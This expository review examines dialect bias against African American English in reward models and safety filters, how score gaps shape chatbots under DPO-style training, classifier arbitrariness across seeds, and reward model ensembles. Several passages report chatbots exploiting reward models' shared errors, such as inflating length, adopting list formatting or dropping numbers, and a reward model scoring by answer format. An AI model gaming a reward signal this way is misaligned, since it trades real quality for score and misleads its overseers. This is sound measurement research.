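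In the table, a positive d means that the mainstream version scored higher. The last two columns count only statistically significant preferences.

| Texts compared | Average d | Range of d | Models favouring mainstream | Models favouring AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated replies | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 |
| Human-written texts | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 |
| Translated replies, mainstream prompt | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 |
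| Translated replies, AAE prompt | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 |

The preference for mainstream English was consistent and fairly large in the translated data but disappeared in the human-written data. The three models that most favoured human-written AAE were all DPO models, whose scores may be odd when there is no prompt. Without the five DPO models, the average d for human-written texts was 0.02, so the ordinary reward models had almost no shared preference.

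Mire and colleagues also measured how closely each text resembled AAE, using the classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). Nine models tended to score human-written texts lower the more they resembled AAE, and the other eight tended to score them higher. They present this as a partial link to the result for translated texts. It is weaker evidence than the paired comparison because texts that look more like AAE may also differ in topic and tone.

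The last two rows of the table show whether the models reward dialect mirroring, which means replying in the user's dialect. A reward model that encouraged mirroring would prefer the mainstream reply when the prompt was mainstream and the AAE reply when the prompt was in AAE. All 17 models preferred the mainstream reply in both cases. The average d was 0.62 for mainstream prompts and 0.57 for AAE prompts, so the user's dialect had little effect on the models' preference.

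### How much the translation explains

The translated texts did not closely resemble AAE as people write it. The dialect classifier gave the chosen replies an average AAE score of 0.06 before translation and 0.10 after it. Human-written AAE scored 0.39, and even the mainstream rewrites of those texts scored 0.19. Part of this difference is due to genre, because the classifier was trained on tweets and the replies read more like encyclopaedia entries or customer service messages. The translation did move the texts toward AAE, and Mire and colleagues argue that this is enough for a relative comparison.

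Spelling may matter more. AAE speakers on Twitter have established spellings, and *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* lists "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". The translation rules produced "intuprite" for "interpret" and "pussen" for "person". A language model may have seen the Twitter spellings many times before it was trained as a reward model, but it has probably seen few like "intuprite". A low score for a reply containing such words could therefore be due to the garbled text rather than the dialect.

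The human-written data fit this explanation. AAE was the original in those data and the mainstream version was the rewrite, while in the translated data AAE was the rewrite. A reward model that scored originals higher than rewrites would score mainstream English higher in the translated data and AAE higher in the human-written data. The averages have those signs, but −0.07 is too close to zero to lend much support.

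But the human-written texts are a poor substitute for chatbot replies. In one pair, "Somebody going get bust for them new breads" corresponds to "Somebody is going to get robbed for that new money". Neither sentence answers a user's question, and a reward model's preference between them may not predict well how it would score medical advice in AAE. The sentences also differ in vocabulary, not only in grammar. A real penalty on AAE replies could therefore be absent from this data.

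Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAE in training could explain part of the lost accuracy. Where the reward models' training data are public, the classifier gave those data average AAE scores between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as the untranslated benchmark. Models trained on so little AAE may plausibly have real difficulty with it, but they would also be unfamiliar with garbled spelling.

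Two further tests could separate the effect of dialect from that of odd spelling. One would add random typing errors to the mainstream replies, as Kim and colleagues did for image prompts, and measure how far the scores fell. The other would apply only the grammar rules, which is fairly easy because *VALUE* uses a rule-based design intended to let researchers test individual features of the dialect. If scores fell sharply for the grammar changes alone, the evidence of a penalty on AAE would be much stronger.

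### The same answer to a question in AAE

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, avoids artificial replies by keeping the answer identical and changing only the dialect of the question. The study covers several stages of language model training, and one part tests ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The questions are reasoning problems, 1,200 in all, and each comes with its correct answer. The measure for each problem is

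gap = score(mainstream question, answer) − score(AAE question, same answer).

A reward model that responded only to meaning would have an average gap of zero. Five models scored mainstream questions significantly higher, three scored AAE questions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The published test statistics imply values of d between −0.31 and 0.42, with an average of about 0.07 across the ten models.

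The direction also varied with the type of problem. The next table combines all ten models, with d again calculated from the test statistics.

| Type of problem | Average gap | d |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | 0.02 |
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Planning | −0.14 | −0.09 |

All the gaps except the one for mathematics are statistically significant, but only the one for algorithms reaches the conventional threshold for a small effect. Elle concludes that every reward model changes its preference with the topic. The combined figures don't establish this, because models with wide scoring scales influence the averages more, and some models might favour the same dialect on every type of problem.

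Elle also compared two reward models that the research institute Ai2 built from versions of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the base version had an average gap of +0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow instructions, had a gap of −0.19. So the preference does not simply carry over from the original language model. But this is a single pair, and two training runs may differ by chance. A larger Ai2 reward model, also built on an instruction-tuned version, had a gap of +0.03, so there is no sign that instruction tuning generally shifts preferences towards AAE.

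Elle also tested single tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Each token was the whole reply to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The dialect tokens scored higher on average, with a d of 0.27 for all five dialects in the study and 0.24 for AAE.

Elle takes this as evidence that reward models don't penalise dialect words as such and that their preferences depend on context. However, the words in the two lists aren't equivalent. "Regardless" and "Calculate" are strange answers to that question in any dialect. The dialect tokens might score higher because more of them are informal or affectionate. Scoring matched pairs, such as "lil" and "little", would be a fairer test.

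### What reasoning problems reveal about safety

Elle's problems contain no harmful requests, and every answer is correct, so the gaps do not show whether a reward model would prefer an unsafe reply when a user writes in AAE. A score gap between prompts may also have no effect on training that only compares replies to the same prompt.

An invented example shows why the gap can mislead. Suppose three reward models each score a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. When the request is in mainstream English, all three give the refusal 2.0 and the harmful answer 1.0. The table shows their scores when the request is in AAE.

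| Reward model | Refusal | Harmful answer | Elle's gap, for the refusal | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | refusal |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | refusal |
| C | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | harmful answer |

Model B has the largest gap but still scores the refusal above the harmful answer by the same margin. Model C has a small gap but scores the harmful answer higher. A safety test therefore needs at least two replies to each prompt, one safe and one unsafe.

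Mire and colleagues did have two replies per prompt, but in their accuracy test they translated both replies into AAE along with the prompt. This situation is unusual because chatbots seldom write in AAE. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) had models continue conversations in AAE. At least one of five grammatical features of the dialect appeared in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of 100 human turns. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found significant differences between model-written text and recorded speech in how often each of seven features occurred.

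More commonly, a user writes in AAE and all of the chatbot's draft replies are in mainstream English. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle reports how often a reward model chooses the better of two replies in this case. Researchers could test this by translating only the prompts in RewardBench into AAE. That would also remove the imbalance in the PIN example, because neither reply would contain odd spelling.

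### A penalty or an unstable preference

All 17 models gave lower scores to replies in rule-generated AAE, whatever the dialect of the prompt. The other tests did not show a consistent penalty. On human-written texts, more models favoured AAE than favoured mainstream English. On reasoning questions, five models favoured mainstream English and three favoured AAE, mostly by small margins.

"An unstable preference" describes this wider evidence better, if it means that the preference varies between models and kinds of text. The SOLAR model, for example, favoured mainstream English in the translated data (d = 0.47) and AAE in the human-written data (d = −0.65). An individual reward model can still be consistently biased on one kind of text, and the opposite bias in other models doesn't help a developer who uses only that one.

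The translated replies are the only texts in either study that resemble what a reward model scores in practice, which is the strongest objection to this reading. Tweets without prompts may be too unusual to reveal a penalty, and Elle's design cannot detect a penalty on AAE replies because no reply is in AAE. If so, the mixed results are less relevant. A penalty on natural AAE replies is plausible but unproven. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting replies written by AAE speakers to ordinary chatbot prompts, which would settle the question.

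### What AAE speakers want from a chatbot

Even if reward models were shown to prefer replies in mainstream English, that would not necessarily be a fault, because some AAE speakers share the preference. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who use AAE. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. A simulated chatbot offered help in AAE for one video and in mainstream English for the other. Participants could accept its suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

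Participants preferred the mainstream chatbot (d = 0.44), found it more trustworthy (0.19) and accepted its help slightly more often (0.12). Some said that the AAE version was more fun or sounded like them, while others found it unnatural or mocking. The test covered only stock phrases that GPT-4 had translated into AAE, not actual answers. The numerical results also leave out about a fifth of the participants, who had not recognised the chatbot's dialect as intended.

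Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, asked 12 university students who regularly use AAE to rate written conversations. Three language models had translated the chatbot's side into light, medium or heavy AAE. The students rated the mainstream version best on every quality, by especially large margins for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role. Heavy AAE, which averaged more than three respellings per turn, did worst. A reward model that gave heavily respelled text low scores would therefore have matched these students' ratings, which is another reason not to treat the low scores in the translated data as prejudice against the dialect.

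The results differed for speech. Eight students rated spoken versions of the conversations and preferred the one that combined mainstream wording with an African American voice. They also rated light AAE in that voice above a mainstream voice on some qualities, including warmth. The samples are tiny and the students came from one university, but the contrast suggests that people can dislike respelled text without disliking AAE in general.

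Poor imitation also can't fully explain why some people don't want chatbots to use AAE. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), participants generally rated AAE written by language models at least as highly as the human originals for coherence and for sounding like something a Black American might say. Basoah and colleagues suggest that some speakers see a machine's use of AAE as claiming an identity it doesn't have, and that others expect software to use mainstream English, though experience might change that expectation.

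Speakers' preferences probably vary by person and task, so a reward model that always favors one dialect will suit some users badly. One option is to let users choose, in which case the model should give a higher score to a good AAE reply when the user has asked for one. Developers could test this by adding the request to the prompt. In Mire and colleagues' mirroring test, the prompt's dialect was the only sign of what the user might want, and many people who write in AAE may be content with an answer in mainstream English.

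## What training on a safety score does to dialect

When a reward model scores one dialect higher than another, the difference affects users only through the chatbot trained on those scores. The effect depends on the size of the score gap and on how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior.

### From a score gap to a habit

Developers rarely train a chatbot for reward alone. It could then settle on a narrow set of replies that exploit the reward model's errors, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective. For one prompt, training maximises

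Σ p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y) / q(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible replies y, r is the reward, q is a reply's probability in the starting model and p is its probability in the trained one. The sum of p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of each unit of it.

The best p follows in three steps:

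1. Write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and move it inside the other logarithm. The objective becomes −β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / [q(y) exp(r(y)/β)]).
2. The terms q(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper set of probabilities, p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*.
3. Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

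After training, a reply's probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose two replies differ only in dialect and start out equally likely. If the mainstream version scores 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(2), or 7.39. The chatbot then gives the mainstream version 88% of the time and the AAE version 12%.

Rafailov and colleagues used values of β between 0.05 and 5 in their experiments. The same gap of 0.2 has very different effects over that range.

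| β | Mainstream version | AAE version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 51% | 49% |

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a gap of 0.2 means little unless you know both β and the reward model's scale.

The final probability also depends on the starting odds. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the result as a shift in the log-odds between two replies, equal to the reward gap divided by β whatever the starting odds. If a chatbot would have chosen the AAE version 5% of the time, a gap of 0.2 against it with β at 0.1 reduces this to 0.7%. Chatbots seldom write in AAE, so a penalty on AAE replies would mostly lower an already low rate.

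The analysis above describes the exact optimum, which proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, only approximates. Real training also stops after a limited number of steps.

### Score differences that cancel

Suppose that a reward model takes 0.5 off the score of every reply when the prompt is in AAE. With β at 0.1, each term q(y) exp(r(y)/β) shrinks by a factor of exp(5), and so does their sum Z. The factor cancels, and the trained chatbot is the same as if the reward model had ignored the prompt's dialect. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions have the same optimal chatbot if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A deduction for AAE in the reply does not cancel, because it shrinks only some of the terms.

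A reward model's score can also depend on the combination of prompt and reply. In the invented example in the previous section, model C scored a refusal 1.9 and a harmful answer 2.1 when the request was in AAE. If the two replies start equally likely and β is 0.1, training raises the probability of the harmful answer to 88%. For the same request in mainstream English, where the refusal scored one point higher than the harmful answer, that probability falls below 0.01%. Model B's scores differed more between the two prompts, but training on them would produce refusals almost every time in both dialects.

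The main gaps in *The Dialect Tax* therefore can't be read directly as effects on training. Because Elle varied only the question, any of these gaps could be a deduction applied equally to every answer, which would cancel. A gap could also include a reaction to the combination of question and answer, but one answer per question isn't enough to tell. Elle warns that reward models may pass their biases on to deployed chatbots. That risk is real, but these gaps don't measure it. The single-token test did vary the reply under a fixed prompt, which is the right design, but its tokens were not matched in meaning.

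Mire and colleagues' mirroring test is more relevant to training because it compared two versions of a reply to the same prompt. But its results are in standard deviations, so converting them into a shift in the chatbot's behaviour would require each model's spread of scores and the β used in training. The doubt about garbled spelling also applies to this test.

### What a filter would ignore

A filter only checks whether a score is above its threshold. If two versions of a reply have safety scores of 0.95 and 0.75, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes both. Training with the same scores as rewards and β at 0.1 would produce the 88 to 12 split. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the filter passes one version and blocks the other, while training would only shift an even split to 55 to 45.

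Deductions that depend on the prompt cancel in training, but a filter that reads the prompt along with the reply could block a harmless answer because the question was in AAE. An audit of a filter should count the verdicts that change because a score crosses the threshold, including those that change with the prompt's dialect. An audit of a reward model should compare replies to the same prompt, even if their scores are far from any threshold.

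### Two experiments from 2021

Two teams measured how using toxicity classifiers to change a language model's output affected dialect. Both used models that are tiny by current standards, and neither used reward training.

In the first, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium less toxic:

- further training on non-toxic comments
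- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states as it writes
- GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text
- a filter that generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

All four used the same online comments labeled for toxicity. The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers compared non-toxic AAE tweets with mainstream versions of the same tweets.

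Before any intervention, perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. As Xu and colleagues turned up the strength of GeDi, the ratio climbed to about 400. That figure belongs to an extreme setting. For their main comparison they used a strength of 0.3, because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity almost infinite. But the direction was the same for every technique they could measure this way, and stronger detoxification always widened the gap. (The filter leaves perplexity unchanged, since it acts only on finished text.)

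Crowdworkers then compared detoxified continuations of 50 tweets in AAE and 50 in mainstream English with the original model's continuations. Every technique reduced toxicity but also lowered quality, and topicality, fluency and style matching all fell further for AAE prompts. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality half as often when the prompt was in AAE as when it was in mainstream English.

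Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to the labels. Crowdworkers often mistake AAE for toxic language, as Sap and colleagues had argued, so a model steered away from text labeled toxic is also steered away from AAE. The same pattern appeared with several techniques, which supports this explanation, but they did not repeat the experiment with better labels. The move from online comments to tweets could also have hurt performance on AAE more, because the original model already handled it worse.

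In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. Their most drastic method removed web pages from the training data if Jigsaw's Perspective service scored their toxicity above a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages.

They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on AAE tweets (5.53) than on mainstream ones (4.77), probably because AAE made up only about 0.07% of the training pages. Removing "toxic" pages raised the loss on both and raised it more on AAE. Welbl and colleagues also gave the models tweets to continue, with these results:

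| Model | Dialect of prompt | At least one of 25 continuations toxic, by Perspective | Average human toxicity rating, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | AAE | 72% | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered data | Mainstream | 59% | 0.10 |
| Strictest filtering | AAE | 22% | 0.02 |
| Strictest filtering | Mainstream | 14% | 0.04 |

Welbl and colleagues point out that human raters, unlike Perspective, found similar toxicity in both dialects, but the two columns are hard to compare. If each continuation in a dialect has the same independent chance of being toxic, Perspective's 72% and 59% correspond to chances of about 5.0% and 3.5%. The human ratings came from 100 samples per row and had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, too large to detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Perspective's gap could be an error, or it could be real but too small for this sample to show.

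Their evidence on identity words is stronger. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". After strong detoxification, human raters considered most continuations scoring above 0.75 harmless. Optimising against the classifier had removed much of the real toxicity, and most of the remaining high scores were the classifier's mistakes.

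### Why the older measure could miss the effect

A large rise in loss on AAE is good evidence of bias, but a small rise doesn't show that there is none. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters on a model's output. If the filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−log(ε) / n.

If a filter accepted every mainstream draft but only 1% of AAE drafts, it would remove almost all AAE from the output. Yet the loss on a 100-token AAE text would rise by no more than 0.046 per token.

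The same arithmetic applies to reward training. When the probability of the AAE version of a reply falls from 50% to 12%, its log-probability drops by 1.43. Averaged over 100 tokens, this raises the loss by 0.014 per token, which would be hard to see on any of the plots from 2021. Counting how often the chatbot writes in each dialect and measuring how well it answers AAE prompts would reveal the change far more reliably.

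### Evidence from newer models

Studies of newer reward models measure scores more often than behaviour. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained a chatbot on the scores they examined. Elle did test finished chatbots with 1 to 12 billion parameters and found that they were 3.1 percentage points less accurate on reasoning problems when the problems were in AAE. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.2 points.

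A dialect gap in a finished chatbot may predate reward training. Elle also measured the loss of nine base models, which had not yet gone through reward training, and found that it was higher on AAE by an average of 0.56. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to compare one chatbot before and after reward training, using AAE and mainstream versions of the same prompts.

Mire and colleagues' results for their five DPO chatbots come close to this. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for p* to express the reward through the chatbot itself:

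r(y) = β log(p(y) / q(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so the difference between two replies' scores measures how far training shifted the odds between them. All five chatbots scored the mainstream version of the translated replies higher, so preference training had moved each of them towards mainstream wording and away from the rule-generated AAE.

This is a change in real chatbots' probabilities, so it is more direct evidence than any score from a separate reward model. But it concerns the same odd spellings as before, and both versions of a reply may be so improbable that no user would ever see either. The human-written texts suggest the opposite, since three of these chatbots favoured AAE on them.

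### Removing the category from the score

One remedy is to train the reward model so that its score carries no information about a sensitive category. *GUARD* (2025), a workshop paper, does this by minimising the mutual information between the two, a quantity that is zero when knowing the score doesn't help anyone guess the category. In simplified form, the reward model minimises

preference loss + λ × I(score; category),

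where I is the mutual information and λ sets its weight. In adversarial training, a second model (the adversary) tries to guess the category from the score. The reward model learns to match people's preferences while making those guesses fail. When a chatbot is then trained on the scores, a bonus for novelty keeps its replies varied.

According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the reward model was nearly neutral on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests of stereotyping. The method also reduced disparities after PPO training on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and handled the 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences. None of these is a test of dialect. A companion abstract, *Idea*, lists extending the method beyond discrete categories as an open problem. This problem applies to dialect, because a reply can contain one feature of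 AAE or a dozen.

Making a safety score independent of a category limits its accuracy when the category is related to safety. Suppose a reward model judges 100 replies about cooking, of which 90 are safe, and 100 about weapons, of which 50 are safe. A perfect score would be correlated with topic, because more of the cooking replies would score high. To remove that correlation, the reward model would have to give high scores to the same share of both groups, and at least 40 of its 200 verdicts would then be wrong. With harm categories like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, the penalty could remove some of what a safety score is supposed to measure.

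Dialect should affect safety scores less than it does, but it is sometimes relevant. If a user asks for a reply in AAE, a reward model whose score doesn't reflect dialect can't favour the reply that complies. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sensitive attributes, which should not affect the result, from unrestricted ones, which may. In its example, a teaching chatbot's advice can depend on a student's age but not on gender. One of the paper's constraints requires equal treatment of sensitive groups only among cases with the same unrestricted attribute. For dialect, that attribute could be whether the user asked for AAE.

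Their constraints also apply to the probability that the reward model ranks the preferred reply above the other one. A deduction that depends only on the prompt lowers both replies' scores equally, so it cancels out of this probability, as it does in training. A penalty on information in the raw score would still apply to that deduction. If the category describes the prompt, the penalty may make the reward model less accurate while removing a difference that would have cancelled anyway. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) combines a similar penalty with a term that preserves information about which reply people prefer. Its tests covered length, flattery and formatting, so it is unknown whether the method would work for dialect.

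A developer with good paired texts could penalise only the score gap between two dialect versions of the same reply to the same prompt. Both versions are equally safe, so closing the gap need not make the reward model less sensitive to harm. The developer could leave out prompts that ask for a particular dialect. Averaging several reward models would take less work, but it helps only where their dialect biases differ, and all 17 models tended to score the same dialect higher on the translated replies.

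## Equally accurate models that give different verdicts

Two models can have different biases and still be equally accurate. An accuracy figure doesn't show which verdicts are right, so a reply could pass one filter and fail another that did equally well in testing.

### How much one accuracy figure leaves open

Suppose two filters judge the same 100 texts and each gets 10 wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so the filters disagree on a text exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they have b errors in common, each has 10 − b errors of its own, and the number of disagreements is

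2 × (10 − b) = 20 − 2b.

| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Two filters that are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% of texts, if they make all the same errors, to 20%, if they share none. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1% of texts and they would disagree on about 18%. Measuring the actual disagreement requires comparing the filters' verdicts text by text.

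### Toxicity classifiers trained with different random seeds

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for toxicity classifiers in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They took a language model with about 355 million parameters and trained it 40 times on the same 4,601 statements from ToxiGen. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose training error was close to or below that of a published classifier. They also trained a smaller model 20 times on 100,000 online comments released by Jigsaw, and kept 16 versions.

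The table shows the share of texts on which at least two versions disagreed, and the average share on which a pair disagreed.

| Test texts | ToxiGen versions: any conflict | ToxiGen versions: average pair | Jigsaw versions: any conflict | Jigsaw versions: average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
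| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues emphasise the 34% and compare those verdicts to a judge flipping a coin. But a text counts towards this figure if just one of 35 versions disagrees with the others, so the figure grows with the number of versions, as the set flip rate grows with the number of rewordings. They calculate that the versions split about 86 to 14 on a typical contested text, which is far from the even split of a coin flip. The figure for pairs is more relevant to users. If a developer had happened to deploy a different version, about 8% of verdicts on these texts would have changed.

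The versions were also not very accurate on most of these texts. The published ToxiGen classifier was right on only 58% of DynaHate, 64% of Social Bias Frames and 68% of HateXplain. On ToxiGen itself, the new versions averaged 85%. By the formula above, two versions that each get 15% of texts wrong and disagree on 6.8% must both be wrong on 11.6%. So about three quarters of one version's errors also occur in another, and only the remaining quarter depend on the seed.

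Ambiguous texts explain some of the conflicts. The versions disagreed more often on texts that human annotators had disagreed about, but they also disagreed on some that every annotator had labelled the same way.

The rate of conflict varied with the group a text was about. Among the ToxiGen versions, it was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and 30% for speech against women or men. Among the Jigsaw versions, it was more than twice as high for racist speech as for speech against women or men, though elsewhere the paper gives figures of 38% for statements about race and 20% for those about women or men. These groups are the targets of the speech, not its authors, so a higher rate could mean that they are less reliably protected from abuse, as well as that texts about them are blocked less predictably. Texts about some groups may also be harder to classify.

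These classifiers are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to newer guard models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a related effect in chatbots, where random choices during text generation changed whether they refused a request. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them. This randomness arises each time a chatbot answers, whereas a training seed has its effect once, during training, and that effect stays hidden in the model.

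### Reward models that agree on test data

Reward models can diverge more in use than on test data, because using them to train chatbots or select replies favours replies unlike those in the test data. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

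The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used them for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two of these reward models picked the same summary.

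| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

Some of this decline is harmless, since 64 summaries will include several of similar quality. A more serious problem is that picking the highest-scoring summary favours those that the reward model scores too highly. When a reward model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, its score for the chosen summary was 2.21 higher than for a random one. When reward models from other pretraining runs scored the same choices, the gain was only 1.68, about a quarter less.

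Reinforcement learning increased the reward models' disagreement about how to rank the chatbot's replies. The disagreement grew as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

### Why averaging removes only some errors

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose that each model's score for a reply is

score = true quality + shared error + own error.

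Averaging m models reduces the errors specific to each model but not the error they share. If the specific errors are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/m. For example, if the shared error and each model's specific error both have variance 0.5, one model has a total error variance of 1.0. The average of five models has 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the average of a hundred has 0.505.

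The results of Eisenstein and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared ensembles of five reward models from the same pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. The next table shows how often the reply selected by an ensemble's average score beat a reply from the starting model, for ensembles of the largest reward models.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
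|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five, same pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may make some of the same errors as the models it judged. The ensembles also did better than single reward models when the judge was PaLM 2, a separate language model, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant replies.

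Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a given prompt does not change how well it fits the human preferences. If the constants differ between models, the average score still ranks the replies in the same order, but the median and minimum become meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair of replies near zero.

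Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared errors that training exploited. When the researchers trained an assistant on an ensemble's scores, the share of its replies in list form rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so the average score rose as well.

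Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most developers, so researchers have since looked for cheaper ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises some of this work. One approach gives a single shared model several output layers, another trains small sets of added weights, and a third averages the weights of several reward models into one. In a comparison of the first two, the added weights did more to stop chatbots exploiting the reward model's errors. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from one pretrained model are less varied than those built from separately pretrained models.

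### Preferences inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model on a published language model, and the choice of base model can affect its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those for words about relationships, such as "love".

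The Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower, though even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words in their top ten. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were not simply ranking certain words higher whatever the question. The differences were small to medium (d of 0.40 to 0.43).

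The public models differ in other ways, too. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical preference data and settings. The same gap appeared and was widest at the start of training. It narrowed during roughly the first third and then stayed about the same.

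More training data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, which largely closed at about 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on Qwen, which favoured relationship words even more than Gemma did, still differed from the others with that much data. A gap also remained between two public reward models trained on over 630,000 preferences, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its leanings as well.

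To trace the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models before reward training. Llama gave relatively higher probability to achievement words and Gemma to relationship words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also treated the log ratio of the two models' probabilities as a reward, as in DPO, and weighted it by the average probability so that words neither model would use did not dominate. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

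The experiment used one-word answers about values and didn't test whether the base model affects safety verdicts. Its main lesson for ensembles is that five reward models built on Llama may share a bias that five built on different bases would not. Mixing bases should therefore help, though bases trained on similar web text may still share errors.

### Accuracy that depends on the form of the test

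Equally accurate reward models may also be right for different reasons, which becomes apparent when the test changes slightly. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the items in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. A third group targeted particular subjects, and some of these were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to correct code.

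The clearest example is in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to recognise the format as well as the mathematics, and both raised its score on the original test.

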